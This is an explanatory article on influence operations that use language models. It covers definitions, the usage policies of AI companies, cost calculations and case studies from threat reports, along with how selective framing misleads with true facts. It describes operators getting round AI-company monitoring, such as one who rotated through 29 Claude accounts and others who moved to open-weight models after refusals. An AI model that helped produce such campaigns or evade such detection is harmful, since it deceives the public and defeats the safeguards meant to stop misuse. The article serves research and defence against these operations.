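# Influence operations and selective framing with language models

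## What an influence operation is and why language models matter to it

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or do while hiding where it comes from, who pays for it, or that the people behind it are working together. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens. Political parties, companies, and private firms that sell the service also run them. Research on online operations grew quickly after Russia interfered in the 2016 American presidential election, when employees of a company in Saint Petersburg posed as Americans on social media. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the kind of text those employees wrote.

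*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines influence operations as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target ...". The paper adds that the definition applies whether or not the message is true, and whoever spreads it. This surprises many people, who think influence operations rely on lies.

### The terms, on one case

Suppose a construction company wants a town to approve a new bridge. It buys a newspaper advertisement, signs it with its own name, and correctly states that the bridge would cut the drive to the hospital by ten minutes. The advertisement is propaganda in the broad sense that Goldstein and colleagues use, because it is a deliberate attempt to shape what people think and do for the benefit of whoever makes it. It is not an influence operation, because nobody has hidden anything.

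Now the company has its staff open a hundred social media accounts in the names of made-up residents, and all of them post the ten-minute figure in the same week. (Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a very similar example, with a hundred fake citizens who share a political view.) This is an influence operation. It is also astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are connected. Each resident is a persona, an invented person with a name, a history and a manner of writing. The posts contain nothing false about the bridge, but they deceive readers about who is speaking. The number of accounts matters because a reader who would dismiss one company's opinion may take notice of a hundred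 neighbours.

Suppose the accounts then post that the old bridge has failed a safety inspection, which the company knows is false. They have now started spreading disinformation. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for false information that people circulate with intent to deceive. A real resident who believes the claim and repeats it under her own name is spreading misinformation, because she doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Someone who invents a failed inspection on his own and posts about it under his own name is spreading disinformation, but he isn't part of an influence operation.

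The company could also avoid using fake accounts. It might secretly control a residents' association with real members and let the association write to the town council. An association used this way is called a front organisation. A social media platform would find no false identities to remove, but this is still an influence operation because the company is hiding its role.

Real operations do use genuine material. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), a threat report, which is a company's public account of misuse it has found and stopped. The operators were promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Three authors at the Migration Policy Institute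 had written one of them, on migration governance, but the website attributed it to an Australian professor of food chemistry and showed her photograph. The copied scholarship made the site look respectable, and the operators used that respectability to promote a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. A fact-checker could have checked the copied articles line by line and still missed the operation. An operator can also mislead with accurate statements without stealing scholarship, by using framing, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of a matter so that readers favour one interpretation.

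### What OpenAI and Anthropic define and prohibit

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, define influence operations slightly differently. OpenAI's definition covers deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". This wording has hardly changed since OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). Anthropic's definition covers efforts to manipulate public discourse and the wider information environment to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination".

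Concealment is essential under OpenAI's definition but only typical under Anthropic's. Anthropic therefore lists among its influence cases four accounts whose users prepared copy for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, which are known Russian state media. Including them is debatable, since a viewer of RT can find out who pays for it. The stronger reason to include them is that one of the users, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had several outlets repeat the same story so that it looked independently confirmed, which is concealed coordination on any definition.

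The rules for customers differ more than the definitions do. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas. Under the heading "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", Anthropic forbids customers to run fake personas or media outlets that mislead people about how widely a view is held. Customers also may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content" meant to influence the public or officials, or build or sell tools for the purpose. The policy covers disinformation under a separate heading. The hundred bridge accounts would break the rules on deceptive campaigns even if every post were accurate.

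OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not use the term "influence operation", but they forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people. Their examples include "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". A help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, specifies that nobody may use the models to produce campaign emails, texts or posts at scale, even if a person reviews each one. Its prohibited examples include fake testimonials, fake voter letters and "other astroturfed activity". OpenAI's stated reason is to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

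OpenAI bans a good deal of political activity that isn't deceptive. For example, a real candidate's openly signed mass email breaks its rules, though it isn't an influence operation. Anthropic has no such general ban, but it forbids mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin.

### Actors, behaviour and content

Investigators usually analyse an operation using the scheme in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) by Camille François, then chief innovation officer of Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. "Actors" are the people who knowingly run a campaign and hide their identity and intent. "Behaviour" is the set of techniques, from automated accounts to paid clicks, that a few people use to look like many. "Content" is what the posts contain. François observed that the American public argued about actors, technology companies policed behaviour, and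 governments worried about content.

Her example of content, behaviour and actor together is a hoax from 11 September 2014. A set of seemingly unconnected Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Videos of the "incident" appeared online, and officials and journalists received alarming messages telling them to take shelter. Local officials soon recognised the content as false. It came out later that the accounts were coordinated to give the impression of a mounting local panic, which is the behaviour. The platforms and the American government took a few more years to confirm the actor, Russia's Internet Research Agency. The actor is harder to identify than the content because any user can read a post, while the platform holds most of the evidence about who controls an account.

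Splitting the three also matters because one of them may be genuine, and someone who looks only at that one will wrongly conclude that there is no influence operation. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of real activists who use fake automated accounts to promote their sincere beliefs, and the Burke Institute had real articles with false bylines.

Platforms now largely use behaviour as the ground for removal. When Facebook took down 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it had acted "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". The content included doctored pictures of politicians in wheelchairs, but Facebook did not have to rule on it. Later that year, in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), the company described its targets as accounts and pages that work together to mislead people about who they are and what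 they are doing. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies where false identities are central to an operation and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. Meta applies it "agnostic of content or ideology", and has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate.

This approach is attractive because a private company does not have to decide which political claims are true. But outsiders can hardly check its enforcement decisions. François complained in 2019 that enforcement against coordinated accounts was opaque at all the major companies, and that some platforms' terms of service prevented research that might have tested it.

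The Carnegie Endowment (2020) extended her scheme to ABCDE by adding "degree" and "effect", and Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation* mentions Alexandre Alaphilippe's proposal for a D that stands for "distribution". Both additions address whether anybody saw an operation or cared about it, which actors, behaviour and content leave out.

### The labour it took in 2016

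The Internet Research Agency is the standard example of what a large operation required before language models. Williams and colleagues put the team at 400 people, who published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of the 2016 campaign. They wrote blogs, comments and tweets, made memes, and invented personas to post them across 470 pages, accounts and groups. By one estimate, the material reached 126 million people on Facebook.

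These numbers are often repeated, but they are not quite consistent. A thousand items a week from 400 people is two or three items each, which is very little for full-time staff. This may be partly because most of them were working on other things. Spyscape's *Inside Russia's Notorious 'Internet Research Agency' Troll Farm*, a weak source, reports that only 80 of the 400 worked on the United States. The weekly figure also cannot cover every platform. New Knowledge, a firm that analysed the data platforms gave the Senate's inquiry, counted 10.4 million tweets, which would be 20,000 a week even over ten years. The thousand items are probably a count for Facebook, or for something equally narrow.

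Whatever the exact output, the operation needed a building full of foreign staff. Goldstein and colleagues describe the slips that expose such accounts, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. To produce many messages with fewer staff, operators pasted the same message into many accounts ("copypasta") or had a program swap a few words according to fixed rules ("spintax"). Both methods cost less than hiring more people, but they are easy to spot once somebody sees several of the messages side by side.

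### What the 2023 forecast predicted

A language model is a neural network, a large statistical model, that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. After further training, the same model can follow instructions to write, translate, summarise or hold a conversation. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, often with stored memory. In *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, Anthropic forbids customers to have agents "automate influence operations or coordinated inauthentic behavior". Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers fixed in training, and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut customers off.

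In 2021 a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the team concluded that no autonomous system at the time could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, but was much more worried about experienced operators using a model. That October CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory held a workshop with 30 specialists, and the paper by Goldstein and colleagues followed in January 2023. The paper is a forecast organised under François's three headings, and its authors called it "inherently speculative".

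They expected cheaper text to draw in more propagandists and to benefit firms that sell influence. They also pointed out that a marketing firm has many legitimate uses for a language model, so AI companies will probably give it access even if it also runs influence operations for clients.

On behaviour, they expected existing methods to grow in scale. Operators could far more often test messages on one platform before moving to the next. They also foresaw tactics that had been impractical with human labour, such as writing a separate article for every combination of reader demographics, or using chatbots to persuade people one at a time. There was some evidence that machine-written text could pass for human writing. In one field experiment, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators replied slightly less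 often to the GPT-3 emails on some topics, with no difference on others.

They predicted that language models would make messages more idiomatic and harder to trace. A model can word the same point differently each time, which removes the repetition that exposes copypasta, though they expected detection systems to turn to other signals. They also expected long articles to become less risky to produce. The "Inside Syria Media Center", a front for Russian military intelligence, was exposed when its invented journalists began plagiarising each other and an editor who had received a submission asked about it. People linked to the Internet Research Agency then hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, but the freelancers found out. A model can write a new article in seconds, so operators would not need to plagiarise or hire freelancers who might discover who employs them.

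The economic part of the forecast rests on a short calculation. Say a person can write *p* posts an hour or review *r* machine-written ones, and a fraction *u* of the machine's posts is usable. To get one usable post, the reviewer has to read 1/*u* of them on average. If the operator reuses an existing model, generating the text costs next to nothing, and the machine is cheaper whenever

*r*/*p* > 1/*u*

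Suppose a propagandist can write 10 posts an hour or review 60 written by a language model. If a quarter of the model's posts are usable, the propagandist approves 15 an hour, and each costs a third less than one written by hand. If only a tenth are usable, the propagandist approves 6 an hour, and writing by hand is cheaper. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) used a fuller model of these costs and put the break-even point at roughly 25% usable output and the largest saving at about 70%. It also showed that monitoring by AI companies imposes little extra cost on propagandists who can switch to an open-weight model. These savings apply only to writing, and Goldstein and colleagues listed other things an operator needs, including a way to distribute the text and an audience susceptible to it.

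They were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but much less sure how. They did not know whether propagandists would train their own models or use general ones, whether governments would agree on norms against the practice, or when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public. Their table for 2022 lists no free online tool for producing state-of-the-art text at scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, weeks before the paper came out.

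## How operators use language models to produce content and manage campaigns

### One video, from script to TikTok

In 2025 a Russian operation known as "Stop News" posted a TikTok video in French that praised the Africa Corps, a Russian military force. The operators, who probably work for a marketing company, used ChatGPT for much of the production, so OpenAI could reconstruct most of the process in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

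The operators began by having ChatGPT write a script in Russian, which for most of their videos was based on a long Russian text they pasted in. They split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT describe suitable footage for each, apparently for another company's video generator. ChatGPT then translated the whole script into French. For other videos, it also wrote a summary and hashtags to help people find them through search engines.

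A caption in the finished video mistakenly uses *ces* ("these") instead of *ses* ("its"), although ChatGPT's translation had the right word. The two words sound the same, and according to OpenAI, the caption came from the soundtrack and nobody with good French proofread it.

The model let these operators make a video in French, which they apparently didn't know, and saved them time on the script and the footage. The operators still chose the subject, the message and the tools, and decided when the video was good enough to post, and they could have paid someone to check the French.

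Other operators edit the model's output more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who used ChatGPT to write long articles on African politics and pasted in a manager's detailed corrections in Russian. One article argued that the president of Angola should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team, though the article gave no sign of this. African news websites published many of the operation's articles under the name of an invented scholar. Editing made at least one article worse. Somebody removed its dashes, probably because readers associate them with AI, and a Ghanaian site published the garbled sentence that resulted.

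According to Anthropic, a Kenyan operator came to Claude with the talking points and hashtags already decided and had it turn them into sets of exactly 50 tweets that looked like the views of ordinary Kenyans. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands.

### What changed at DC Weekly

These cases show what operators ask models for, but not whether models make an operation more productive. The best evidence on that comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian operation, which used it mainly to make invented stories look credible. Members of Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated one such story, which claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site was filler around these stories,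 consisting of news taken from elsewhere and published under the names of journalists who did not exist.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 22,889 articles the site ran from April to November 2023, using a nearly complete copy that the researchers had downloaded before the exposure. Until 20 September, every article was copied from one of a small group of outlets, mainly RT and the Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site. The operators only replaced the outlet's name with their own. From that day on, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still often matched an article that another outlet had published the same day. One of the first new articles carried a notice saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

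More of the operators' instructions leaked into later articles. Some were requests for a political slant, and others show that a model also scored possible source articles for importance. A Fox News report on alleged abuses by the tax authorities and a story about a threat to police officers both scored 75. The operators presumably used the highest-scoring articles, but it isn't known whether a person or a program chose them.

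After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that period because the site had published much less in the two months just before the change, and comparing with those months would have made the increase look even larger.

They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and from these shares they calculated the article's entropy,

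*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i*. Entropy is zero if an article is about one topic only, and it rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45. It rose for every number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48. They call this "almost twice" as high, but it is an increase of 55%. A bigger problem is that they averaged over single articles, so the figure measures how many topics one article mixes. A site with 28 articles, each purely about a different topic, would score zero.

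The change in sources is better evidence of breadth. Copying only worked with outlets that already had the slant the operators wanted, and there were few of those. With a model, they could translate and slant a Fox News article or a Russian one as needed. A separate classifier showed much more about guns in October than in June (the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69), more about crime and international affairs, and less American domestic news. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could explain some of this, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

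Finally, the researchers tested whether the articles had become less convincing. They showed American adults recruited online ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site began using GPT-3 and ten from after. The 880 people in the final sample rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the site's credibility was practically the same (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, *p* = 0.513). With only ten articles from each period, the study could have missed a small loss of persuasiveness. Still, the older articles were written by professional partisan writers, so GPT-3 had a fairly high standard to match.

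A before-and-after comparison can show that output jumped at a known date, but the operators chose that date, and the comparison can't separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes they made around then. A bigger budget could have paid for both the model and more articles, and the slow summer may mean that they were reorganising anyway. Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out other internal changes, and that the shift in topics may have been accidental. Comparing DC Weekly with a similar site that kept on copying would help, but no other outlet in the network posed as American.

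The increase may have happened because the model gave the operators many more articles to choose from, and perhaps selected articles for them. Saving effort on writing would be an odd explanation, because the operators previously copied and pasted, which takes less effort than any rewriting.

### What a usable post costs

For an operator who writes original posts, the savings are easier to calculate. The 2023 forecast's break-even rule, with *r* drafts reviewed an hour and a share *u* of them usable, becomes a price once it includes the cost of generating a draft, *g*, and the hourly wage, *w*:

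cost per usable post = (*g* + *w*/*r*) / *u*

A propagandist who is paid $20 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour costs $2 a post. If the same person instead reviews 60 drafts an hour written by a language model, each draft costs about 33 cents in labor and half a cent to generate. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 68 cents.

Wages account for 67 of those 68 cents. If a better model makes 95% of the drafts usable, the cost falls to 36 cents. Even a perfect model can't bring it below 34 cents as long as a person reads every draft at the same speed. If nobody reads the drafts, a post costs half a cent. An operator who already uses a model therefore has a strong incentive to stop checking its work, which may be why DC Weekly published the instructions it had given its model.

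Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* calculates how much propagandists could save by having a language model draft posts for people to review. From job advertisements and press reports, Musser estimated that Russian propagandists earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, an average labor cost of 44 cents a post. Musser assumed that reviewing a post is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing one, and drew 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. If 75% of the drafts were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million posts.

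The reviewing speed is the least reliable of these inputs, since it comes from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code. $3 million is not much for a government that publishes ten million posts. Musser also points out that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts.

The formula can also include the cost of bans. Suppose that after each ban, the operator in the example spends an hour, or $20, setting up new accounts. The AI company would have to ban him about once every thirty drafts to make using its model as expensive as writing by hand. CSET, which published Musser's summary of the work, concedes that such high detection rates would be extremely hard to achieve. The operator can also switch to an open-weight model. If 45% of its drafts are usable instead of 50%, a post costs 75 cents, so bans can add at most about eight cents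 a post before switching becomes cheaper. Musser estimates that in a similar case monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts.

In October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models that the wider programme ran on its own machines.

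### Fixed batches in Bangladesh

Anthropic found that one person in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, ran a fake-news operation in Bengali supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the uprising of July 2024. There was no evidence that the party directed or paid for it.

The operator wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The total was at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions. Claude does not generate images, so the descriptions probably went to another company's model. The material then passed through a fixed set of cloud folders and became audio and video. A second program scheduled the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead, and the operator also planned to use the material in livestreams on Facebook and TikTok.

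Almost all the human decisions came at the start, when the operator chose which parties to attack and set the tone, which was to be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough "so even village people understand". After that, the pipeline ran with very little supervision, though it was a fixed sequence of steps and not an AI agent. The operator wrote in their notes that "no one knows the news is fake".

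The operator also went through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and detection. One person could evidently keep switching accounts that many times, though Anthropic doesn't say how many it banned during the operation. Videos matching Claude's output appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no sign that they reached a wider audience.

### Manuals, plans and reports to the boss

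Three Iranian institutions used the same model for a different purpose, and Anthropic removed one account connected to each. The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization belongs to the culture ministry and works through cultural attachés abroad. The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi ran a "cognitive warfare" command room out of a seminary in Mashhad. The Bina Cultural Observatory is part of another state propaganda body.

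The operators used Claude to turn government intelligence bulletins into posts and other material in six languages, including Urdu, Malay and Spanish. Some of it was meant to look like the work of foreign writers. But much of what they asked for was office work, such as operating manuals, campaign plans, systems of personas, databases of people to target, and schedules for when supporting accounts should amplify a message. They also had Claude write a nine-part plan for influence abroad for the culture ministry, and an organisational plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The operators hid their location because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran, but they named their employers in conversation and put official branding in the footers of documents.

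Anthropic says that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office. That is plausible for the documents, but Anthropic can't see whether people followed them. The model may have replaced planners in the Mashhad group, but the group still had dozens of activists to repackage the security services' reports, and it paid to spread the results through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

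In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to manage staff at a radio station. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and created a system for scoring the staff's articles. The operator then entered the scores and asked Claude which employees to keep and which to dismiss.

The most common management task seems to be writing to superiors. The Chinese user polished status reports with a language model, and the probable Chinese operators in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) used one to edit work reports as well as comments and cartoons. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* documented internal reporting in a Russian and an Iranian operation. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians'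 updates to their bosses gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. In a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help with instructions that required 20 posts a day from every fake account and a daily progress report. These documents are useful to investigators, but operators have every reason to exaggerate in them, and they can meet a posting quota even if nobody reads the posts.

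### Is the output any good?

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine operations in *Cheap Tricks*, a November report for Graphika, and found that AI had increased the operations' speed and scale while the quality stayed low. The flaws included poor grammar, watermarks on AI-generated profile pictures, stiff artificial presenters and websites built from the same template. CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left prompts in its articles. A network that was very likely Chinese rewrote reports from the state broadcaster CGTN to hide their origin, then published some of them with pictures that still had the CGTN logo. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy think expectations of more sophisticated operations were largely overstated, and public engagement figures showed little reach among real users.

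Researchers who start from published material are more likely to notice operations that leave their prompts in the text, so their sample probably makes the output look worse than it is. Also, many of the flaws are in pictures and video, and readers in the DC Weekly survey had no particular trouble with the text.

AI companies can find operations from what users type, before anyone has seen the result, so their cases should include more competent operations. Some of the 2026 cases involve competent operations. Sputnik Africa posted text from Claude word for word, and an employee of a Russian state outlet used Claude to prepare at least one piece that went on air. African editors accepted the articles attributed to the invented scholar. In each case, people with some editorial skill chose or checked the text, which is the expensive part of the cost formula.

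In other operations, people still produced the more convincing material. The Burke Institute stole its scholarship, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT had written only the promotional posts. Some of the institute's worst English was in articles that didn't come from ChatGPT. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a cruder machine translation had left the Russian word for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname, untranslated. The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operation used ChatGPT for other tasks, including making fake leaked documents.

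The 2026 cases weaken Graphika's finding about quality, at least for edited text, but have much less effect on its finding about reach. Anthropic saw little or no authentic engagement with most of the content it traced, and the widest audiences belonged to state broadcasters that already had them. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different accounts on X posted one each. The most successful tweet had over 150,000 views and the least successful had 57. OpenAI attributed the difference to the accounts, which had more than 600,000 followers and 827 followers respectively.

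## How selective framing misleads with true facts

The operators of DC Weekly used GPT-3 to slant ordinary news reports while leaving many of the facts unchanged. This is framing, which communication researchers were studying long before language models existed. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the best-known account, in which a complete frame contains a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. During the Cold War, for example, American news treated civil wars abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side. Omissions can matter as much as what a frame includes, because readers can't weigh an explanation they have never come across.

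### One library, two stories

Suppose a town library announces new opening hours from March, and a reporter collects six true facts. On Thursdays, the library will stay open until 8 p.m. instead of 5. In a survey, six in ten users had asked for evening hours. The library will close on Mondays. Its weekly hours will fall from 45 to 40. A pensioners' reading group has met there on Mondays for eleven years. The money saved will buy children's books.

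One newspaper prints this:

> **Library to open late after readers ask for evenings.** The town library will stay open until 8 p.m. on Thursdays from March. Six in ten users had asked for evening hours. The library will close on Mondays and spend the money it saves on children's books.

Another prints this:

> Library cuts hours, and pensioners must find a new day. The town library will cut its opening hours from 45 a week to 40 in March. It will close on Mondays, the day a pensioners' reading group has met there for eleven years. It will open later on Thursdays.

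| Fact | "Open late" article | "Cuts hours" article |
|---|---|---|
| Open until 8 p.m. on Thursdays | Stressed (headline, first sentence) | Selected, but in the last sentence |
| Six in ten users asked for evenings | Stressed (headline, second sentence) | Omitted |
| Savings buy children's books | Selected | Omitted |
| Closed on Mondays | Selected, but beside the children's books | Selected, beside the reading group |
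| Hours fall from 45 to 40 | Omitted | Stressed (headline, first sentence) |
| Reading group meets on Mondays | Omitted | Stressed (headline, second sentence) |

The first article implies that people with jobs couldn't get to the library, and that the library listened and fixed the problem. The second implies that the problem is a shrinking service, that the library is to blame, and that the obvious remedy is to keep opening on Mondays. Neither article states any of this outright, and a fact-checker would pass both.

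The two articles use emphasis frames, which emphasize different aspects of an issue. Equivalence frames put the same information in different but logically equivalent forms (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). The second newspaper could have used equivalence frames by writing that four in ten users did not ask for evening hours, or by giving the library's loss as about 260 hours a year instead of five a week.

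In a famous experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

Experiments with equivalence frames are easier to interpret because the information stays the same, or nearly the same. The wording can still reveal the speaker's view, since someone who says that four in ten users did *not* ask for evening hours probably opposes evening hours. But politicians and journalists mostly frame issues by choosing which facts to emphasize, as do the operators in the cases below.

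### The same story for opposite readers

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Anthropic found that the agency used Claude to write articles for the sites and to rewrite the work of real journalists. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

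The agency would have Claude rewrite a news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, much like the two library articles. It also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories into unrelated regions without their original context. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.

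Anthropic thinks the network supported whichever side was paying at the time. That would explain the opposite slants, but Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were. Its best lead is the sites' 318 articles on the Congo conflict, which mostly supported the Congolese government but made up less than 4% of the total. Much of the rest may have been filler to make the sites look like newspapers, as at DC Weekly, and to raise their search rankings. If so, the agency may have chosen many of the slants to suit each site's supposed readers, without anyone paying for them.

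The network also published invented stories, so it didn't rely on framing alone.

### Dropping the source and the doubt

The people who used Claude for editorial work for Russian state media worked largely with existing material. The former editor of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor rewrote Telegram posts in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service, and also supplied content to a supposedly independent Telegram channel where the Kremlin's views read like local commentary. An employee of a state-owned outlet condensed newswire reports and statements from Russia's foreign intelligence service and defence ministry into headlines, screen captions and tickers.

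Editing of this kind can remove a claim's source and any doubt the source expressed, both of which readers need. Suppose the library reporter's notes contain this sentence: "A councillor who voted against the new hours says the library may have undercounted its Monday visitors." If an editor removes the source, it becomes "The library may have undercounted its Monday visitors." If the editor also removes the doubt, it becomes "The library undercounted its Monday visitors."

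Both cuts are framing in Entman's sense, since the editor selects the claim and omits what readers would use to discount it. But unlike the choice of facts in the library articles, deleting words can also turn an accurate report into a false one. The councillor did make the claim, so the original sentence is true whether or not the library miscounted, whereas the last version is false if the library counted correctly.

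Anthropic caught a user connected to Russian state media telling Claude to drop its caveats that some claims were unverified and present everything as confirmed. The operators of a fake Malaysian news site republished articles from Xinhua, CGTN and Sputnik without the signs that they came from state media.

Readers react differently when they think a source is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model tried to talk people out of a misconception. On a scale from 0 to 4, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on average, but by only 0.86 among people who had first received the stronger of two warnings that the model was politically biased. The warning removed more than a quarter of the effect, so an operator who hides a state broadcaster's name probably makes its content a good deal more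 persuasive. However, the model in this experiment was correcting people, so the warning made a correction less effective.

### Real worries about electricity bills

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign posed as Americans of various backgrounds. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

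The people running the operation started with a regional newspaper's report about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. They used ChatGPT to turn the report into comic strips and short comments, and accounts that were probably fake posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories. The posts defined the problem as rising household bills, blamed data centres and AI, and complained that ordinary people were subsidising an industry. This framing implied the remedy, so the posts hardly needed to state it.

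Many Americans sincerely hold this view, and readers who followed the links would have found real reporting. The accounts misled readers about who was speaking and why. OpenAI has a stake in public opinion of data centres, but the evidence of where the accounts came from doesn't depend on who is right about electricity prices.

The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign attacked American trade and technology policy. Its operators told ChatGPT that the cartoons should show only President Trump, with no imagery of China or Xi Jinping, which made a dispute between two governments look as if it involved only one. A network of accounts that was probably connected to the campaign also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. A fact-checker can refute that claim but has nothing to refute in a cartoon of Trump. OpenAI found no sign that either campaign spread beyond its own accounts.

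### How researchers measure a frame

To find out how often a frame appears, researchers usually start with a codebook, a list of frames with written rules for recognising each one. One widely used set consists of responsibility, conflict, human interest, morality and economic consequences. For human interest, coders might check whether the article shows how the issue affects a particular person. At least two people then code the same articles separately, and the researchers check how closely they agree.

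Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, even if both are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), people judged whether sentences argued that social media was good for society, bad, both or neither. They agreed 84.1% of the time. The kappa was 0.76, which implies that they would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance.

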